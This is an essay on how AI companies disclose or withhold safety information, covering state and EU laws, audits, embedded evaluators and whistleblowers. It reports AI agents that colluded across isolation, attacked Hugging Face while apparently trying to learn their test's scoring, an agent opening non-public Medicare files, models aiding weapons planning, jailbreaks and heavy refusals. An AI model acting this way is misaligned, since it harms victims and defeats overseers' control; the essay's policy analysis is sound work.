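In 2025 OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and both companies published the results. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that o3 was better aligned with safety goals than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with requests to plan terrorist attacks and design bioweapons. OpenAI found Claude more prone to certain jailbreaks than its own models. In a test of whether models make things up, Claude avoided false statements partly by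 refusing to answer up to 70% of the time.

Anthropic and OpenAI both warned that the tests were artificial, and Anthropic admitted that its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models. Still, each company published results that made its own models look bad. The exercise also shows that a company can publish a competitor's weaknesses without seeming hostile if the competitor has agreed to it.

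The companies have published safety methods too, including Anthropic's technique of training a model to follow written principles. In 2026 Z.AI helped publish its framework for open-weight releases, Meta disclosed unflattering facts about Muse Spark's behaviour in tests, and Anthropic did the same about its own security. Companies therefore don't hide everything useful or embarrassing, but we can't tell from these examples what share of it they publish.

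Companies can share information more privately through the Frontier Model Forum, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. The full agreement isn't public, and the published description doesn't appear to cover methods for making models safer. Sharing those methods too would make the warnings more useful, for example by giving companies a way to control a model that can act on its own.

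### Sharing without a market for safety

Customers pay for a model that doesn't embarrass them or delete their files. They have much less reason to pay extra for a slightly lower risk of human extinction, because nearly all of the benefit would go to people who didn't pay for it. A commenter on the LessWrong post compares this to climate change, where companies care too little about their own emissions because other people suffer most of the harm.

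A company that has already discovered a safety method can give it away and still use it, even if no competitor would buy the method and no customer would choose the company for having discovered it. The company gives up only the time spent writing the method up and any business it loses when competitors improve. If customers don't choose models by their extinction risk, it loses almost no business by sharing a method that reduces only that risk.

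Many safety methods also help with everyday problems. A technique that stops a model from secretly using a customer's computers for its own purposes might prevent a catastrophe, but it would also save the customer money, so the company that discovered it might want to keep it secret. Sharing methods for free also doesn't pay for the research behind them, so companies need some other reason to do that research, such as regulation, reputation or their own concern about the danger.

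### What competition law allows

Competition law doesn't normally stop a company from publishing a safety method, because the company makes that decision alone. The main American and European rules on cooperation forbid agreements between companies that unduly restrict competition. Companies that meet privately to talk about safety should therefore avoid discussing prices, customers and launch dates. American courts weigh the benefits of joint research against its harms instead of treating it as automatically illegal. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems if the sharing was properly designed. Warning a competitor about a jailbreak is similar to sharing that kind of information.

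Two cases about car pollution show how cooperation between companies can lead to antitrust action. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued American carmakers that had agreed to share their pollution-control patents, accusing them of using the agreement to avoid competing to develop and install better devices. The carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because German carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

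AI companies could probably share a method for making models more honest, but agreeing with each other not to use a better method would carry serious legal risk. A private agreement to delay new models would also be riskier than sharing research, because it would limit what customers could buy. Companies that want to slow down together may need a law or official approval.

### Measuring what stays inside

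An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could list every safety project a company finished in a year and record why it didn't publish some of them. Suppose a company finished 200 projects and published 60. If 110 of the others were too minor to write up, 20 could help attackers and 10 were commercially sensitive, the company would be hoarding at most 5% of its work. If instead 20 were minor, 20 could help attackers and 100 were commercially sensitive, hoarding would be a serious problem. The auditor would have to check the company's stated reasons. The counts could also mislead, because a single important method could matter more than dozens of minor ones.

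Companies could also register safety experiments before they know the results, as medical researchers do with drug trials. If a company published 60% of the experiments that made its models look good and 20% of those that made them look bad, fear of bad publicity would be a likely explanation. The register could stay sealed for a year or two to protect unfinished ideas.

Outsiders could already do part of this work by recording each author's employer for the papers used in *Whose Safety?* and comparing Google DeepMind's safety output before and after the 2025 rules. If that output fell from, say, 60 papers a year to 30, while DeepMind kept the same number of safety researchers and other companies published as much as before, it would suggest that the rules had reduced safety publishing. Outsiders would also need to check whether DeepMind was publishing results in blog posts instead.

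## Can outsiders check a company that keeps secrets?

An auditor could count the safety projects a company keeps to itself only if the company opened its files. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that force AI companies to disclose some of the contents of those files. Companies still mostly decide what to black out, so whether outsiders can check them depends largely on whether someone independent can read the originals.

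### What the state laws require

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the full text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the abandoned AI diffusion rule. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

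Such a company has to publish a safety plan that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the danger, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. With each new model, it also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses a reasonable mistake made in good faith.

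Other information goes only to the state. About every three months, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It also reports "critical safety incidents" to the office. The public can't obtain either kind of report through a records request, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymized summary of the incidents each year.

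New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of this. Illinois became the first state to require independent audits when its governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duties begin** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| **Deadline for reporting a critical incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
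| **Yearly independent audit** | No | No | Yes |
| **Special protection for AI whistleblowers** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Highest fine for one violation** | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine. None of the three laws requires a company to publish safety research it is holding back.

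OpenAI has endorsed the states' approach as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

### Who decides what to black out

All three laws let a company decide for itself what it needs to remove to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years.

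Suppose a company publishes a safety plan and notes that it removed two paragraphs about network defences to protect its cybersecurity. Readers can't tell whether it removed a description of a good firewall or an admission that it didn't have one. A company can, however, publish an unwelcome conclusion and still withhold the details an attacker would want. Anthropic did this in its August risk report, which said its security was not sufficient against state hackers.

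Redactions must be "necessary", so the state's attorney general has grounds to sue over one that isn't. The attorney general could then seek the unredacted original in court, which is presumably why companies have to keep it. But the attorney general must first suspect that the company removed too much, and may find no sign of that in the published version.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger rule, which would have let the attorney general read the unredacted safety plan. After the governor negotiated changes, lawmakers replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same redaction clause as California's law. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator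 that can add reporting rules later. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that these rules could require follow-up information about incidents.

Illinois comes closest to an independent check. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes. The auditor has to check compliance with the part of the act that includes the rule on redactions, so an auditor could report that a company blacked out more than it needed to. However, the company then redacts the auditor's report itself, and even the attorney general is entitled only to the redacted copy. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the act as leaving these redactions to the company's discretion.

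### What Brussels can demand

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

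Under the code's safety chapter, a company sends a report on each advanced model to the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The company publishes only a summary, and only if publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. It can leave out details that would weaken its security or expose sensitive commercial information.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, including how companies protect models from physical, human and AI-related threats. The other set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Press reports often combined the two, as in the AFP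 story in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), so readers could wrongly conclude that all of these companies had to explain their security.

The Commission did not name any recipients at first. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that it had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026)). She suggested companies' warnings about their own models might be partly marketing, but said a company that considers its system very dangerous shouldn't sell it.

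A company that gives the European Commission false or incomplete answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the answers aren't good enough, the Commission can test the model itself and, in serious cases, restrict its sale in Europe. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what companies tell it.

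The main difference from the American state laws is that the Commission can demand information that a company has left out of its public documents, so the company doesn't have final control over what the regulator sees. The public gains much less from this power. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies to its requests for information, and such a request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

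### Two incidents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI had little chance to keep the incident secret. It could still have said little about the cause, but it published a technical report on 26 August. Two outside organisations also published reports that day: METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

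Hugging Face could describe what happened on its own servers, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* added what had happened on OpenAI's side. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how their test would be scored, rather than to steal the answers.

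Outsiders could hardly have learned this from the victim, and it changes what other developers should do. After a single agent broke out, a company might look for a hole in that agent's container, but if hundreds cooperated, it also needs to watch for communication between agents. METR published all this without giving anyone the model's weights or a recipe for training it.

The second incident happened in June, when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told Australia on 10 September, at least ten days later and more than ten weeks after the agent opened the files.

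A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have expired by 3 September at the latest. But the state laws probably wouldn't have applied to either incident, because they define a critical safety incident very narrowly. It has to involve one of the following:

- someone stealing, altering or gaining access to a model's weights, if this leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
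- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Nobody is known to have died or been injured in either case. A lawyer might argue that the agents' behaviour before the Hugging Face attack met the last condition, but OpenAI could dispute that. Under the first condition, a company would not have to report that China had copied its best model unless somebody was hurt as a result. States that want to know about such thefts should remove the requirement of death or injury. Even then, the company would report to an American state agency, and the laws wouldn't require it to warn Australia.

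These two cases suggest that outsiders learn most when a victim speaks first and the company then gives independent investigators its records. Neither step is guaranteed, especially when an accident stays inside the company's own network.

### Governments withhold findings too

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days trying to break several AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST, the American standards agency, ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation. The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a 2025 WIRED investigation. Meta's Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu.

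NIST never published the finished report. People familiar with it told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the only public explanation comes from these sources.

Security could justify withholding the exact prompts until the companies had fixed the flaws. Some could start on the fixes immediately because their representatives attended the exercise. But the participants also found that parts of NIST's testing guidelines were too vague to be useful. Every company that uses the guidelines needs that finding, which is of no use to attackers. In July 2025 the Trump administration published a plan that called for more tests of this kind, but it did not release the results of this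 one with it.

A company that gives its secrets only to the government can therefore still leave the public uninformed, even when the government finds something important.

### Confidential audits

Companies regularly let accountants read their private records and publish an opinion that investors can rely on. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose similar audits for AI companies. The auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against outside standards. They could interview staff and examine the inside of a model, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, and the minutes of safety decisions.

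One proposal for auditing AI companies sets out four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, which the proposal recommends that leading companies adopt soon, auditors see more private information and take less on trust. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

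Suppose a company claims that only 40 employees can copy its weights. For a low level of assurance, an auditor might read the list of names. For a higher level, the auditor would compare the list with the access logs and interview some administrators. To rule out deception, the auditor would have to establish that the company hadn't falsified the logs or hidden a second copy of the weights.

Illinois will require a more limited audit. The auditor decides whether a company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own safety plan. If the company promised to test each new model for one week, the auditor can confirm that it ran the tests for that long, but doesn't have to say whether a week is enough. A company can therefore make its audits easier to pass by promising less. The audit would at least expose a company that broke its promises, and critics could object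 to weak promises because the plan would be published.

In Illinois, the company pays for its own audit. It can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither party can have a financial interest in the other. But an auditor who finds too many problems may not be hired again. Suppose five auditors each have a 20% chance of passing a company with poor safeguards. If the company can quietly try them all, it has about a 67% chance that at least one will pass it. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts to prevent this, along with waiting periods before auditors take jobs at AI companies, a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and other ways of paying auditors. Illinois already plans to divide the cost of administering its law among the large developers. It could fund audits with a similar levy and choose the auditors itself.

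Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, which would benefit from a larger market for audits. The proposal also depends on having enough people who understand both AI and auditing. When the Illinois bill was in committee, the state senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Lawmakers then added rules on competence, but the trade group TechNet still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" (CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). Many audits involve such judgements, which is a good reason for auditors to publish their methods. Illinois requires them to do so, though the company can make redactions.

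### Evaluators inside the company

A yearly audit can miss a lot. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days, and they want continuous monitoring as well. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company all year, could do some of that monitoring. The evaluator might read the logs of unreleased models, attend safety meetings, and warn the public or a regulator before a launch. With access to the right logs, an embedded evaluator might have noticed in June that an agent had opened Medicare files.

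Anthropic's and OpenAI's September pledges to admit embedded evaluators are voluntary, so either company could later narrow or abandon its pledge, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause development. The closest legal requirement in the United States is the Illinois audit, which doesn't start until 2028. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is an encouraging example of what outsiders can do with a company's records, but it came after the damage was done.

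To judge whether a company has kept its pledge, outsiders need to know the evaluators' names, who pays them, what they can access, and whether they can publish criticism without the company's permission. An evaluator who needs permission is more like a consultant than an independent reviewer. Evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may become reluctant to embarrass them, so it would help to replace the evaluators regularly.

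### Employees who speak up

Employees already know a company's secrets, so protecting those who report a danger doesn't require the company to give anyone new access. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended both this protection and outside evaluation, under the motto "trust but verify".

A company can discourage its employees from speaking. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to the shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back any shares, and it released former employees from the promise.

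An agreement not to share weights or training code with competitors protects something a thief could use. OpenAI's agreement also covered criticism based entirely on public information, which protected only the company's reputation. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for an anonymous way to report dangers to the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets, but wanted the freedom to go public if no adequate channel existed.

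California's law grants part of this. A company can't use a contract to stop employees from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, or punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give whoever uses it a monthly update. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) wrongly presents this channel as an improvement Illinois made on California's approach.

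The special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer like Jacob Coxon, who trained models, might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The special protection also doesn't cover telling a journalist, which is how the public learned about OpenAI's exit agreements and Google DeepMind's publication rules.

The ways of checking differ in who sees the secrets and how much the public finds out:

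| | Who sees the secrets | Who pays | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois audit** | An auditor, under the company's security rules | The company | A summary and a redacted report |
| **Audit proposed by Brundage and colleagues** | Auditors, with some material open to only part of the team | Usually the company, until someone finds a better arrangement | A summary or redacted report, with its level of assurance |
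| **Embedded evaluators** | Outsiders working inside the company | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the evaluators' freedom to publish |
| **EU information request** | Commission officials | The company pays to prepare its answers, and taxpayers fund the review | Little, unless the Commission acts |
| **Employee report in California** | Officials or managers who receive the report | The company runs the internal channel, and the state handles reports to officials | A yearly summary without names |

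### Is every new insider a new leak?

Trade groups warned that the Illinois audits could expose sensitive systems, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes SB315 requiring annual third-party audits for frontier AI*, though OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The warning fits RAND's advice to tell as few people as possible. An auditor who works for five companies is an attractive target, because a foreign agency that recruits him could learn about all five. The Commission's files could be just as attractive if they describe how several leading developers protect their models.

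Auditors add less risk when more people already know the secret. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, adding ten auditors to 500 employees raises the chance of at least one leak from 39.4% to 40.0%. Adding ten to a group of 20 raises it by about half, from 2% to 3%.

Auditors seldom need the secrets that only 20 people at a company know. They can test whether a model helps with bioweapons without learning how the company made it cheaper to train, and they can check how well the model's weights are protected without copying them. Illinois lets companies require auditors to work on site, sign confidentiality agreements, and leave without notes or copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyse some records and give the auditor only the result, although the auditor would have to trust that system.

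These precautions work less well when auditors need to check the secret itself. If a new training method might teach a model to deceive people, someone outside the team has to understand the method. One or two vetted specialists could study it on the company's premises, while the other auditors see only the specialists' conclusion.

Auditors can also make a company more secure. If they find that 200 of the 500 employees don't need the secret, and the company removes those employees' access, 300 employees and 10 auditors know it. The chance of a leak in the following year falls from 39.4% to 26.7%.
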